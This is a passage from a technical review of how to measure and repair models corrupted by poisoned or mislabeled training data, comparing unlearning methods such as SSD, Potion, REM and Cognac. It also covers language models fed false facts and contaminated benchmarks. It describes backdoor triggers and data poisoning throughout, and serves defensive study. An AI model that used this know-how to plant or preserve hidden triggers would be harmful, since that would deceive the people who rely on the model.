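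Plain error would have exposed both failures, but it also rises when the model misclassifies a cat as a frog, a mistake unrelated to the swapped labels. Targeted error measures only the confusion that the bad data caused, so it makes sense to report both measures.

Neither should be expected to reach zero, because cats and dogs look alike and a model that never trained on a wrong label will still mix up some of them. Goel and colleagues found that unlearning was hardest for very similar classes, which is why they report results for cats and dogs and for maples and oaks. To find out how much confusion is left over from the bad labels, a developer has to compare the model with a clean reference model.

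### Testing on the training images or on new ones

Researchers can calculate all these error rates on the corrupted training images, using their true labels, or on new images of the same kind. In their 2022 paper, Goel and colleagues use errors on the training images to assess what the model memorized and errors on new images to assess what it generalized.

Memorized errors appear with much less bad data than generalized errors do. When Goel and colleagues swapped labels between two classes, corrupting 1% of the data set was enough to detect memorized errors that a method had failed to remove, while detecting generalized errors took 5%. When they used random wrong labels instead, the errors were clear on the training images but too weak on new images to measure how much a method had removed.

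The two kinds of error can also change independently. Goel and colleagues trained some of their original models with two techniques that discourage memorization, stopping training early and CutMix, which blends parts of different pictures. Both techniques greatly reduced the errors on the mislabeled training images, but the models confused the two classes in new pictures about as much as before. A developer who checked only the training images would have thought most of the damage was gone.

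*MUBox* contains examples of the opposite. Li and colleagues flipped labels between five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes and trucks, and then gave each unlearning method the complete list of mislabeled images. They measured accuracy on test images and "forgetting accuracy", which they interpret as an attack success rate. In this experiment, forgetting accuracy is how often the model still gives the mislabeled training images their wrong labels.

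With 2,500 mislabeled images, four methods restored test accuracy but left forgetting accuracy high, so the models still reproduced the bad labels on those images. Five others lowered forgetting accuracy but made test accuracy worse. Forgetting accuracy has the same limitation as ASR, since a low value doesn't show that the model now classifies the mislabeled images correctly.

A few remaining memorized errors may be harmless if the developer uses the model only to classify new pictures. But they matter as much as any other errors if the model will also classify the pictures it trained on, for example to sort an existing archive.

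The type of corruption also affects which images to test. A few hundred random label errors will hardly change accuracy on new images, so the developer has to test the mislabeled images themselves. For a trigger, testing either new images or the corrupted training images should be enough, since accuracy on the two rose and fell together in the tests by Schoepf and colleagues. For swapped labels, it is safer to test both.

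Testing a method on training images can be misleading, because the method may have trained on those same images. In the running example, suppose the developer corrects the labels of the 400 identified images and trains the model until it has memorized them. The model would then classify at least 80% of the 500 bad images correctly, even if the patch still worked on every new picture. Schoepf and colleagues' results suggest that this didn't happen with the methods they tested, but a test on new patched pictures would rule it out.

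Papers use the same names for different versions of these measures:

| Source | Name of the measure | Pictures tested | Answer counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Corrected accuracy | New pictures from the affected domain | True class |
| Schoepf and Foster | Poison "healed" | New pictures with the trigger | True class |
| Schoepf and colleagues | "Healed" | Corrupted training images | True class |
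| *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* | Corrected accuracy | The manipulated set | Depends on the corruption |
| Mozafari and colleagues | ASR | Training images with the trigger | Attacker's class |
| Li and colleagues, *MUBox* | ASR | Test pictures with the trigger, including the attacker's class | Attacker's class |

The two "healed" scores come from papers with the same lead author, but one is measured on new images and the other on training images. This difference probably matters little for a trigger, but for random label errors it could reverse the conclusion about whether a method worked.

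*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* takes the term "corrected accuracy" from Goel and colleagues but defines it as accuracy on the manipulated data. The paper measures retain accuracy on a held-out test set. For backdoors, higher corrected accuracy is better, as in the original definition. In the label-correction experiments, the ideal score is instead 90%, the share of samples whose labels had not been flipped.

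That target makes sense if the paper scores the model against the corrupted labels, one in ten of which is wrong. A model that classified every picture correctly would then disagree with 10% of the labels, and a model that scored 100% would have reproduced every labeling mistake. Under Goel and colleagues' definition, by contrast, 100% would be a perfect repair.

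## Measuring how close the model comes to a fully clean one

A repaired model that classifies 75% of affected pictures correctly could have recovered almost completely if the task is hard, or poorly if a clean model scores 99%. Researchers therefore compare the repaired model with the corrupted model it came from and with a clean reference model.

### Recovery rate

Mozafari and colleagues calculate a recovery rate, the share of the gap between the corrupted model and the clean reference model that a correction closes:

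Recovery rate = (repaired − corrupted) / (clean reference − corrupted)

In one of their experiments, 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images had random wrong labels. The corrupted model scored 51.9% on ordinary test images and the clean reference model 98.4%. They then applied their own method, CUTS, which subtracts a parameter change that imitates the corruption, and the model scored 91.8%:

(91.8 − 51.9) / (98.4 − 51.9) = 39.9 / 46.5 = 86%

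So about one-seventh of the damage remained.

For a backdoor, the calculation has to use corrected accuracy instead of clean accuracy. One of the team's poisoned CIFAR-100 models scored 69.7% on ordinary images, slightly more than the clean reference model's 68.8%, so it had no gap in clean accuracy to close.

The recovery rate becomes unreliable when the bad data has done little damage. The table shows what happened when Mozafari and colleagues simply trained the corrupted model further on 1,000 correctly labeled images:

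| Data set | Wrong labels | Corrupted | Clean reference | Repaired | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 51.9% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 88.2% | 90.2% | 87.1% | −55% |

With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the whole gap to the clean model is 1.7 percentage points. Another method, SAP, scored 97.0% in the same test, which is a recovery rate of 6%. The difference between 6% and 35% comes from 50 of the 10,000 test images. Because the published accuracies are rounded to one decimal place, the true rate behind the 35% could be from 29% to 41%, while the 86% for CUTS moves by only about 0.2 points either way. The runs also used a single fixed random seed, so the results don't show how much a different seed would change them.

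A negative recovery rate means the correction made the model worse. In the CIFAR-100 case, accuracy fell by 1.1 points when the gap to the clean model was 2.0 points, so the recovery rate was −55%. The rate has no lower limit. As a control, Mozafari and colleagues moved the parameters of their models in a random direction. The accuracy of a CIFAR-100 network trained from random initial parameters fell from 52.6% to 1.2%. The clean reference was 66.9%, so the recovery rate was −359%.

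Such values can dominate an average. The 91% and −55% in the table average 18%, but the two corrections together recovered 41.2 of the 48.5 percentage points that the models had lost, or 85%. Before using an average recovery rate to compare methods, readers should check whether it includes settings with small gaps.

### How much of the bad data a method needs

A recovery rate describes a repair at one identified fraction, α. The threshold measure from Goel and colleagues instead gives the smallest α at which a method reaches a set share, such as 0.9, of the clean reference model's corrected accuracy:

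α_min = the smallest α for which Acc_corr(U, α) ≥ 0.9 × Acc_corr(U*)

Here U is the unlearning method and U* is the clean reference model. On the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, partial retraining has an α_min above 0.8. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks the parameters that are unusually important for the identified images, restored corrected accuracy when 10% of the poisoned images were identified, the smallest fraction tested.

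This measure scores a method by the number of identified records it needs, and a lower number is better. The number matters to a developer because identifying each record takes work. In the running example, a random audit takes about 40,000 more inspections to find nine-tenths of the bad images than to find one-tenth.

α_min does not account for harm to other inputs. SSD lowered accuracy on unpatched CIFAR-10 pictures by an average of 8.9 percentage points, but this drop does not affect its α_min. A method may also have no α_min. SSD had none for swapped labels because it never improved on the original model.

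When the fault is mild, a corrupted model can meet the 0.9 target before any repair. On the CIFAR-10 data with 10% wrong labels, the corrupted model would pass if the target were applied to clean accuracy, because its 96.9% is already 98% of the fully clean model's 98.6%.

The choice of 0.9 as the threshold also matters. Suppose one method reaches 91% of the clean reference model's accuracy at α = 0.3 and never improves, while another stays at 89% until α = 0.9 and then reaches 100%. The first has a much better α_min, but a developer who has found nearly all the bad data should use the second. Plotting corrected accuracy against α, as Goel and colleagues do, shows both the first method's early success and the second's higher final accuracy. It also takes a lot of computation. With ten fractions and three random seeds, they had to run each method 30 times for each data set and type of corruption.

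### Matching the clean model's answers one by one

Two models with the same accuracy can make errors on different images. If each gets 1,000 of 10,000 test images wrong and they have no errors in common, both score 90%, but they disagree on 2,000 images. A recovery rate of 100% therefore doesn't show that the model makes the same predictions as a fully clean one.

A stricter target is for the repaired model to give the same output as the clean reference model on each input. Mozafari and colleagues define the goal of a correction this way. They take the average difference between the two models' outputs,

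Δ = average over inputs x of d(repaired model's output on x, clean reference model's output on x)

and call the correction successful if Δ is below a small tolerance. The distance d could be the squared difference between the scores that the two models give each class. In their experiments they measure success by accuracy and attack success rate, which are easier to interpret.

The choice of inputs affects this target too. Mozafari and colleagues average over the training mixture, so if 2% of the images carry a trigger, a large mismatch on those images adds only a fiftieth of its size to Δ. A developer would need a very small tolerance, or a separate average for triggered inputs, to detect a working backdoor.

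*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) shows how far accuracy and matching can diverge. It studies language models that have trained on the questions of a benchmark, a standard test of ability. The training answers are correct, but seeing them inflates the models' scores, so the repair aims to find out what a model would have scored without having seen the questions. The paper measures distance from an uncontaminated model in two ways. One is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the answer choices, averaged over questions. The other is the absolute difference between the probabilities the two models give the correct answer, also averaged over questions.

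The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on questions that had leaked into its training data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The recovery rates can be calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Recovery rate | KL divergence | Difference on correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | 43.4% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Contaminated | 60.6% | 0% | 0.84 | 0.231 |
| Questions reworded, choices shuffled | 51.8% | 51% | 0.96 | 0.230 |
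| DeconIEP | 42.7% | 104% | 0.62 | 0.219 |
| Sun and colleagues' debiasing | 43.7% | 98% | 0.56 | 0.148 |

Rewording the questions and shuffling the choices closed half the accuracy gap but moved the model's probabilities further from the uncontaminated model's. DeconIEP, an earlier method that uses a clean model as a guide, brought accuracy down to the right level, but largely by lowering scores on the wrong questions. The model's probability for the correct answer still differed from the uncontaminated model's by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 23 before the repair.

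Sun and colleagues' own method lowers the probability of the correct answer on questions where several contaminated models disagree about it, because such disagreement suggests memorization. The resulting model came closer to the clean one on both distances, but its accuracy on questions that had not leaked fell from 42.2% to 30.0%.

Even a perfectly repaired model won't exactly match a clean one, because training is partly random. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the outputs of five clean models. A sensible tolerance would be the distance between one clean model and the average of the others, since a repaired model within that distance is as similar to clean models as they are to each other.

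Whether the repaired model should match the clean one depends on the developer's purpose. A match makes sense for decontamination, where the developer wants to know how a clean model would behave, including its mistakes. But if the goal is to remove a backdoor from an image classifier, a repaired model would score worse for avoiding some of the clean model's mistakes, even though avoiding them is an improvement.

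### Which model counts as clean

All these measures depend on the reference model, which is usually trained on all the data except the manipulated set. Mozafari and colleagues call this model "an upper bound for any corrective unlearning method", but it learns from less data than a model trained on all the images with correct labels.

The choice of reference can change the recovery rate considerably. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the clean remainder of CIFAR-100 scored 68.1% when 10% of the labels were wrong, but only 45.4% when 80% were wrong and the remainder was much smaller. The model corrupted by 80% wrong labels scored 6.7%, so a repair that raised it to 45.4% would have a recovery rate of 100%. A reference trained with correct labels on every image would probably score at least 68.1%, which would put the same repair's recovery rate at about 63% at most.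 The choice matters much less for a model already trained on a large collection of other images. With a pretrained CLIP network, the reference score fell only from 90.2% to 86.9%.

In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024) train their reference model on the corrected data. They study graph neural networks, which classify each item in a network, such as a paper in a citation network, partly by using the items it is linked to. Deleting a mislabeled item therefore also removes information about its neighbors, which correcting the label would keep. When the bad data is false links added to the graph, deletion and correction give the same reference, because removing those links restores the original graph.

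Kolipaka and colleagues report that their method, Cognac, recovers most of the corrected-data model's performance with as little as 5% of the bad data identified, and that it outperforms retraining without the identified data. Retraining with only 5% of the bad data identified leaves nearly all of it in the training set, so outperforming retraining is weak evidence that a model is close to a fully clean one. The comparison with the corrected-data model is more informative.

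Unlearning methods can do better than retraining on the remaining clean data. Santana and Cordeiro shuffled the labels of 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images and replaced another 30% with pictures from other classes. The corrupted model scored 89.3%, and a model retrained without the bad images scored 75.6%. Two unlearning methods, Random Labeling and SalUn, scored higher than the retrained model.

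The size of the drop is puzzling. Retraining scored 91.0% in the team's test with 60% of the images replaced, which should also leave about 20,000 correctly labeled images. The 75.6% may therefore reflect something other than the loss of data.

The recovery rate stops making sense in a case like this. Lowering accuracy from 89.3% to 80% would give a recovery rate of 68%, because the numerator and denominator are both negative, while raising accuracy would give a negative rate.

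Vedernikov (2026), in *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, avoids this by calculating the rate only when the reference does better than the original model. The task is to judge from video how engaged a person appears, and the labels are subjective. Vedernikov ranks the people in the training set by the model's average loss on their clips, removes those with the highest loss, and uses a model retrained without them as the reference. Their labels may be wrong, but a high loss may also mean that they behave unusually.

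With three people removed, the unlearning method had a recovery rate of 89.3% on the EngageNet data set and 92.5% on DAiSEE. On EngageNet, unlearning raised accuracy from 68.91% to 70.49%, compared with 70.68% for the reference model. The validation set has 1,071 clips of 11 people, so the reference model classified about 19 more clips correctly than the original model, and the unlearned model about 17 more. The gap between the original and reference models was smaller on DAiSEE, at 1.46 points. The recovery rates are high, but they could change substantially if a few clips were classified differently.

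The reference also changes with the number of people removed. With five removed from EngageNet instead of three, its advantage over the original model fell from 1.77 points to 1.49, perhaps because some of the extra people had been useful examples. This makes recovery rates hard to compare across settings:

| People removed from EngageNet | Original model | Unlearned model | Reference | Recovery rate |
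|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.91% | 69.75% | 69.93% | 82.4% |
| 3 | 68.91% | 70.49% | 70.68% | 89.3% |
| 5 | 68.91% | 70.12% | 70.40% | 81.2% |

Removing five people's data gave a more accurate model than removing one person's, but a lower recovery rate. In effect, Vedernikov measures how well unlearning imitates partial retraining. This also measures repair only if the removed data includes nearly all the bad data.

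Sun and colleagues handle the loss of data differently, by splitting the benchmark at random into halves and training the contaminated model on one half and the uncontaminated model on the other. Both models also train on the same 110,000 other examples. Because both train on the same amount of this kind of question, the difference between them comes from training on the particular questions. If the reference had trained on neither half, it might have scored lower because it had less training on the format, and a correction that matched it would have removed real ability.

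A developer who would discard the bad records should compare the repaired model with one trained only on the clean records. A developer who could have the bad records relabeled should compare it with one trained on the corrected data, to see what relabeling might gain. When few records are bad, as in the running example, these two comparison models hardly differ.

### Whether a language model regains what it knew

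Researchers sometimes corrupt a good model themselves, so they can use the original as the clean reference instead of retraining one. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) started with the language model Llama-3 8B, which correctly answered 65.8% of 1,051 factual questions about 50 famous people. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false claims, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and trained the model further on them. They then applied three unlearning methods, using the bad passages but no documents stating the correct facts, and checked whether the model's original answers came back.

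The three methods differ in how they use the bad passages. Gradient ascent changes the parameters to make the passages less likely. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the passages away from those of the corrupted model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the passages less likely, but its updates get weaker as their probability falls.

In one setting, each passage mixed five wrong facts with four correct facts about unrelated subjects, and accuracy fell to 45.7%. The last three columns of the table cover only the questions that the original model got right and the corrupted model got wrong.

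| Method | Accuracy | Recovery rate | Correct answer restored | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | −52% | 21% | 66% | 12% |
| KL | 42.0% | −19% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| NPO | 63.4% | 88% | 73% | 20% | 6% |

All three methods removed most of the wrong answers, so a test of forgetting alone would show little difference between them. Gradient ascent usually replaced one wrong answer with another, the same failure that a low attack success rate can hide in an image classifier. Overall accuracy fell because gradient ascent also lost 32% of the correct answers that had survived the corruption, compared with 4% for NPO.

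Even NPO's 88% overstates how close it brought the model to its original state. NPO kept 96% of the original correct answers that had survived and restored 73% of those that had been lost. Together these account for at most 58.8% of all the questions, yet the model answered 63.4% correctly. If the published figures cover the same questions, at least 4.6% of all the questions must be ones that the original model got wrong and this model got right. These new correct answers offset some of the original ones that the model did not regain.

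The recovery rate again depends on the initial damage. When the passages contained only wrong facts, accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, to 61.5%. NPO raised it to 63.1%, almost the same final accuracy as in the table, but the recovery rate was 38% instead of 88%.

Rezaei and colleagues found that NPO was better at restoring the kinds of facts on which the original model was accurate, such as citizenship, than those on which it was less accurate, such as causes of death or awards. They also found that the KL method's accuracy in the setting above rose from 42.0% to 57.7% when the identified passages it was given contained only the wrong facts.

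None of the methods worked against a more chaotic corruption. The researchers replaced common names in ordinary passages with the names of five of the famous people, so that everything about some "John" became a claim about Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%. The best result after unlearning was 32.4%, a recovery rate of 4%.

The successes come from a fairly favorable case. The model learned the correct facts first and the wrong ones later, and the corruption and the unlearning changed the same small set of added parameters. NPO could restore facts without retraining on them, so the corruption must have left much of the original knowledge in the model. If wrong documents are present from the start of training, the model may never learn the correct facts, leaving no earlier state to restore.

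### Scores that combine two measures

Some papers multiply two measures into a single score, so that they can rank methods. For backdoors, Mozafari and colleagues use a "poison unlearning score":

Score = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

An advantage of multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that fail, rather than averaging the two, is that a model must do well on both to score highly. A ruined model with a clean accuracy of 10% and an attack success rate of zero scores 10%, whereas the average of 10% and 100% would be 55%. A poisoned model whose backdoor always works scores zero, however accurate it is on ordinary pictures.

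But the score leaves out corrected accuracy. The table compares a proper repair with the earlier example of a model that calls every patched picture a frog. Both have a clean accuracy of 90%:

| Model | Attack success rate | Corrected accuracy | Clean accuracy × (1 − ASR) | Clean accuracy × corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properly repaired | 1% | 90% | 89% | 81% |
| Calls every patched picture a frog | 0% | about 10% | 90% | 9% |

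By the poison unlearning score, the broken model is slightly better. Replacing (1 − ASR) with corrected accuracy puts them in the right order.

Very different models can also get the same score. A model with 90% clean accuracy and a backdoor that works 20% of the time scores 72%, as does a model with about 73% clean accuracy and a backdoor that works 1% of the time. A hospital worried about an attacker and a company sorting holiday photographs would probably choose differently between them. The best possible score varies with the task. The clean reference models averaged 94.5 in one set of experiments by Mozafari and colleagues and 85.8 in another, so a score of 85 could be excellent or mediocre.

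Schoepf and colleagues multiply accuracy on clean data, which they call "utility", by accuracy on the corrupted training images, which they call "healed". A model that labels every image a frog would get a low score. The problem is that they average the scores over 30 combinations of three kinds of corruption and ten fractions of the corrupted data identified.

A method that scores 55% in every combination has the same average as one that scores 82% on two kinds of corruption and 1% on the third. In Schoepf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, gradient ascent averaged 55.5%, ahead of retraining at 48.5%. They warn that gradient ascent fails on whole groups of tasks and that the average does not show this.

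The published error margins describe the uncertainty of the average, not this variation. Potion, a method designed for backdoor triggers, averaged 36.2% with a standard error of 3.6 points. If that average covers 90 runs, with three random seeds for each combination, the standard deviation between runs was about 34 points, nearly as large as the average. Potion averaged 49.4% for healed and 53.1% for utility, and the product of those two averages is only 26%. The average of the products, 36.2%, is higher because Potion tended to do well on both measures in some settings and badly on both in others.

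An average can also look respectable without any unlearning. Schoepf and colleagues trained a vision transformer, another type of image network, on corrupted pictures of house numbers. Before unlearning, it scored 51.0%, because it had memorized relatively few of the random and swapped labels and already gave many of those images their true class. On the same task, Bad Teacher scored 52.4%, which was hardly an improvement, and retraining scored 56.4%, which was a small one. They also publish separate scores for each corruption and identified fraction, which are more useful than the average to a developer with one faulty model to repair.

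## How unlearning methods score when judged by repair

Goel and colleagues tested four unlearning methods alongside partial retraining, using the same poisoned and mislabeled images. When the developer had identified 80% or fewer of the bad images, none of the five methods both removed the trigger and corrected the swapped labels. The table shows how long each method took on average and how much it changed accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images.

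| Method | Minutes | Accuracy change, trigger | Accuracy change, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial retraining | 49.9 | +0.75 | +0.44 |
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | 10.5 | +0.97 | +0.79 |
| SCRUB | 16.9 | +0.69 | −3.27 |
| Bad Teacher | 33.2 | +0.29 | +0.23 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | 1.8 | −8.94 | −1.63 |

SSD reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures the most in the trigger experiment, but it was the only method that removed the backdoor when the developer had found just a small part of the poisoned data. A developer who chose a method by its accuracy on ordinary pictures would have picked fine-tuning, which left the backdoor in place.

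### Methods that relearn the fault

Fine-tuning continues the original training on only the retained data, in the hope that the network will forget what it no longer trains on. Goel and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps of 512 images, or about ten passes through the data. In the running example, the model would train on each of the 100 missed images about ten times. It already classifies them as airplanes, which matches their labels, so the loss on them is close to zero and nothing in the training counteracts the backdoor.

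When labels are swapped, training on the correctly labeled cats and dogs does counteract the mistake. Fine-tuning did better than SCRUB in this case, but the developer still had to find a large share of the mislabeled images.

SCRUB alternates its forgetting step with a preservation step, which trains on the retained data using both the labels and the original model's answers as targets. If a truck image with the patch was missed and remains in the retained data, both targets are "airplane", so the preservation step reinforces the backdoor. Only the first 200 of SCRUB's 1,000 steps included forgetting, so the model could relearn the backdoor during the other 800.

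SCRUB still removed the trigger better than fine-tuning did, but it worked well only when the developer had found most of the poison, and only with certain settings.

Bad Teacher trains the model to give random predictions on the identified images and to keep its original predictions on the retained data. In the running example, the model would learn to classify 400 patched pictures at random and to keep classifying the other 100 as "airplane". This training doesn't teach it the true class of the patched pictures, which helps explain the method's poor corrected accuracy.

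### Selective Synaptic Dampening

SSD does no further training. It looks for weights that matter much more for the identified images than for the rest of the data, and shrinks them. To estimate a weight's importance, it uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is roughly the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Write F_i for the importance of weight θ_i on the identified images and R_i for its importance on the retained data. The rule is:

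If F_i > c · R_i, replace θ_i with θ_i · min(λ · R_i / F_i, 1). Otherwise, leave θ_i alone.

The threshold c determines how many weights change, and λ determines how much they shrink. Suppose a weight of 0.6 is 800 times as important for the identified images, and c and λ are both 50. The new weight is 0.6 × 50/800, or about 0.04.

The missed images affect this calculation only through the average R_i, where tens of thousands of clean images outnumber them. Suppose the developer has found just 50 of the 500 patched images, and some weight matters equally for every patched image and not at all for other images. The 450 missed images make up 0.9% of the retained data, so the weight is about 110 times as important for the identified images as for the retained data on average. SSD can therefore find this weight without a complete list of the poisoned images.

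SSD removed the trigger's effect on photographs when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified, and it also worked with small fractions identified on the PCam tissue scans used by Goel and colleagues. The repaired models correctly classified most of the poisoned training images too, so a developer could use them to relabel those images.

Accuracy on unpatched CIFAR-10 pictures fell by 8.94 points, which nearly doubled the error rate. On CIFAR-100, it fell by 3.25 points. The results also depended heavily on c and λ, and the researchers reported the best of 50 combinations for each setting.

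On swapped labels, SSD never improved on the original model, even when all the mislabeled images were identified. Goel and colleagues suggest that a few weights link the patch to the attacker's class, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many weights that the network also needs for other things. To check this, they plotted the importance ratio F_i / R_i for every weight. A few weights in the poisoned model had ratios as high as about 800, while no ratio reached 200 in the model trained on swapped labels.

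The plot fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the amount of bad data also affects the ratio. The CIFAR-10 experiments swapped labels on 5,000 images but poisoned only 500. If half of the mislabeled images remain in the retained data, even a weight that matters only for mislabeled images has a ratio of about 19. But the amount of bad data can't fully explain SSD's failure, because SSD also failed on CIFAR-100, where both experiments corrupted 1% of the images.

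### Potion

Schoepf and Foster kept SSD's basic approach in Potion and tried to reduce the damage. They suspected that SSD shrinks useful weights because its importance estimates are noisy. For example, if a weight's true importance is 0.01 for both groups of images but its estimate for the retained data is 0.0001, the ratio is 100 instead of 1. SSD may then shrink a weight unrelated to the trigger.

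Potion measures importance by how much the length of the model's output vector, ‖f(x)‖, changes with each weight, averaged over N images:

Importance of θ_i = (1/N) · Σ_k |∂‖f(x_k)‖ / ∂θ_i|

Calculating importance from the derivative of ‖f‖, the length of the model's output, needs no labels. An earlier variant of SSD, called LF, used the squared length. The derivative of ‖f‖² is 2‖f‖ times the derivative of ‖f‖, so squaring gives extra influence to images that produce large outputs. In a small simulation by Schoepf and Foster, squaring produced more extreme importance values.

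Potion also has an automatic search that shrinks more and more weights until the model stops giving the attacker's label to most of the identified images. The researchers tested each change in the same CIFAR experiments as partial retraining. "Healed" again means accuracy on patched test pictures relative to the clean reference model's.

| Method | Healed | Accuracy change | Healed, one image identified | Accuracy change, one image |
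|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original poisoned model | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% | 0 |
| SSD, tuned as Goel and colleagues did | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0 |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.5% | −3.8 | 18.2% | 0 |
| LF with Potion's search | 92.5% | −2.6 | 60.6% | −5.9 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |

The full method healed 93.72% and lowered accuracy by 1.41 points. Most of the extra healing came from the search and from measuring importance without labels. Dropping the square mainly reduced the damage. Healing 68% from one poisoned image is impressive because partial retraining achieved almost nothing in that case, but the standard deviation was about 15 points. Potion took 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 for retraining.

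Potion did less well on some other triggers. The next table shows what share of the gap to the clean reference model Potion and partial retraining each closed, calculated from the published averages. The tests used a pretrained vision transformer.

| Data set | Trigger | Potion | Partial retraining | Potion's accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | White patch | 97% | 15% | −0.5 |
| Imagenette | Patch in a random corner | 95% | 21% | −1.6 |
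| Imagenette | Faint waves over the whole picture | 78% | 14% | −2.1 |
| ImageNet | White patch | 67% | 32% | −0.4 |
| ImageNet | Faint waves over the whole picture | 43% | 38% | −0.7 |

For the faint waves on ImageNet, Potion did only slightly better than partial retraining. SSD with Potion's search healed 75.7%, compared with Potion's 68.0%, but lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. Schoepf and Foster suspect that waves are harder to remove because they are mixed into the whole picture, while a patch is a separate object.

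Potion's developers didn't test it on wrong labels, arguing that mislabeled images have no common feature to remove. Schoepf and colleagues later did, and the results support that decision. Potion reduced clean accuracy from 89.9% to 53.1%, averaged over random errors, swapped labels and a trigger. If the network has memorized the bad labels separately, in many different parts of the network, Potion's search may ruin the model before it removes their effect.

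### Redirection for Erasing Memory

Schoepf and colleagues wanted one method that would work on all three kinds of corruption. They started from example-tied dropout (ETD), an earlier training scheme that gives each image its own small set of neurons in addition to those all images share. Features peculiar to one image tend to end up in that image's own neurons, which the developer switches off after training. This works against random label errors but not against a trigger, because a trigger appears in many images and the shared neurons learn it.

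Their method, Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM), adds the extra neurons only after the developer has discovered the bad data. It has four steps:

1. Add new, randomly initialized neurons to the trained network.
2. Use negative preference optimization (NPO) on the original part of the network, to make it stop giving the identified images their bad labels. NPO uses only the identified images, so the missed ones can't bring the fault back at this stage, but the network becomes less accurate.
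3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the identified images with their bad labels. Every image passes through the whole original network and a fifth of the new neurons. That fifth is chosen at random for each ordinary image, but all identified images share the same one. At the same time, keep applying NPO to the original part.
4. Discard the new neurons.

Training on known bad labels is meant to make the shared path through the new neurons absorb the fault. A patched image that was missed will use some of the same neurons by chance, so its bad label may also be easier to learn through that path than by changing the original network. In a test with half the poisoned images identified, the enlarged network still gave most poisoned images the attacker's label, but the original part stopped doing so.

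The table gives the researchers' utility × healed score, averaged over the ten identified fractions and three kinds of corruption. The networks had half their usual capacity. Imagenette had 100 corrupted images, and the other two data sets had 1,000 each.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 73.4 | 73.3 | 61.0 |
| NPO alone | 56.4 | 65.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 55.5 | 67.1 | 38.1 |
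| Partial retraining | 48.5 | 56.4 | 51.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 44.5 | 54.1 | – |
| SCRUB | 42.7 | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| Bad Teacher | 41.6 | 52.4 | 38.1 |
| Potion | 36.2 | Ran out of memory | 42.6 |
| No unlearning | 31.7 | 51.0 | 24.7 |

REM came first on all three datasets, scoring 73.40 on CIFAR-10 against 48.52 for partial retraining. The ranking below it varied a good deal between datasets. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the identified images, came second on SVHN and last among the unlearning methods on Imagenette. SCRUB ranked low on CIFAR-10 but second on Imagenette, where at most 90 bad images were left for it to relearn.

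REM can correct errors that nobody has found. With half of 1,000 random label errors identified, it classified about 77% of all the mislabeled images correctly. Even if that includes every identified image, it also includes more than half of the unidentified ones. This result is partly due to the smaller network, which never memorized all the errors.

REM's score fell to 59.7 on a full-sized CIFAR-10 network, which memorizes more of the bad labels, but REM still scored higher than NPO (47.2) and partial retraining (40.4).

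Most of REM's improvement over NPO alone seems to come from restoring the network's accuracy while preventing it from relearning the identified labels, rather than from the redirection it is named after. Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential, but when they replaced it with fine-tuning on the retained data while still applying NPO, the CIFAR-10 score fell only from 73.4 to 69.8.

A version of REM that gives every bad image the same path, whether or not the image has been found, scored slightly higher than ordinary REM. No developer could use this version in practice, but its score suggests that a better way of steering the missed images might still help.

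ETD is a surprisingly strong alternative for a developer who can adopt it before training. A network trained with it scored 50.1 on CIFAR-10 without any unlearning, slightly more than partial retraining. It can't replace REM, because it does nothing about triggers and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

### Cognac

Kolipaka and colleagues presented Cognac, their method for graph neural networks, at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They tested it on false links between two classes and on swapped labels, with as little as 5% of the bad links or items identified.

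Cognac first identifies which items the known bad ones have affected. In a network with n layers, an item can influence only items within n links of it. Cognac inverts the features of the known bad items, runs the network again, and selects the nearby items whose outputs change most.

It then alternates between two kinds of training. One changes the vectors that the network uses to represent items. For an affected item v, an ordinary neighbor p and a known bad item b, the loss is

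L = −log σ(z_v · z_p) − log σ(−z_v · z_b)

where z is an item's vector and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as v becomes more like its ordinary neighbor and less like the bad item. The other kind of training raises the loss on the bad items' labels and lowers it on the remaining data, using separate step sizes so that neither overwhelms the other.

Kolipaka and colleagues think this search is a large part of why Cognac works from so few examples, because some affected neighbors may be undiscovered bad items. The table shows what each kind of training contributed on CS, a network of computer science authors, and Cora, a network of papers that cite one another.

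| Model | CS: affected classes | CS: other classes | Cora: affected classes | Cora: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.3% | 89.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Neighbor training only | 47.2% | 89.8% | 42.1% | 60.5% |
| Label training only | 67.2% | 86.6% | 59.9% | 61.3% |
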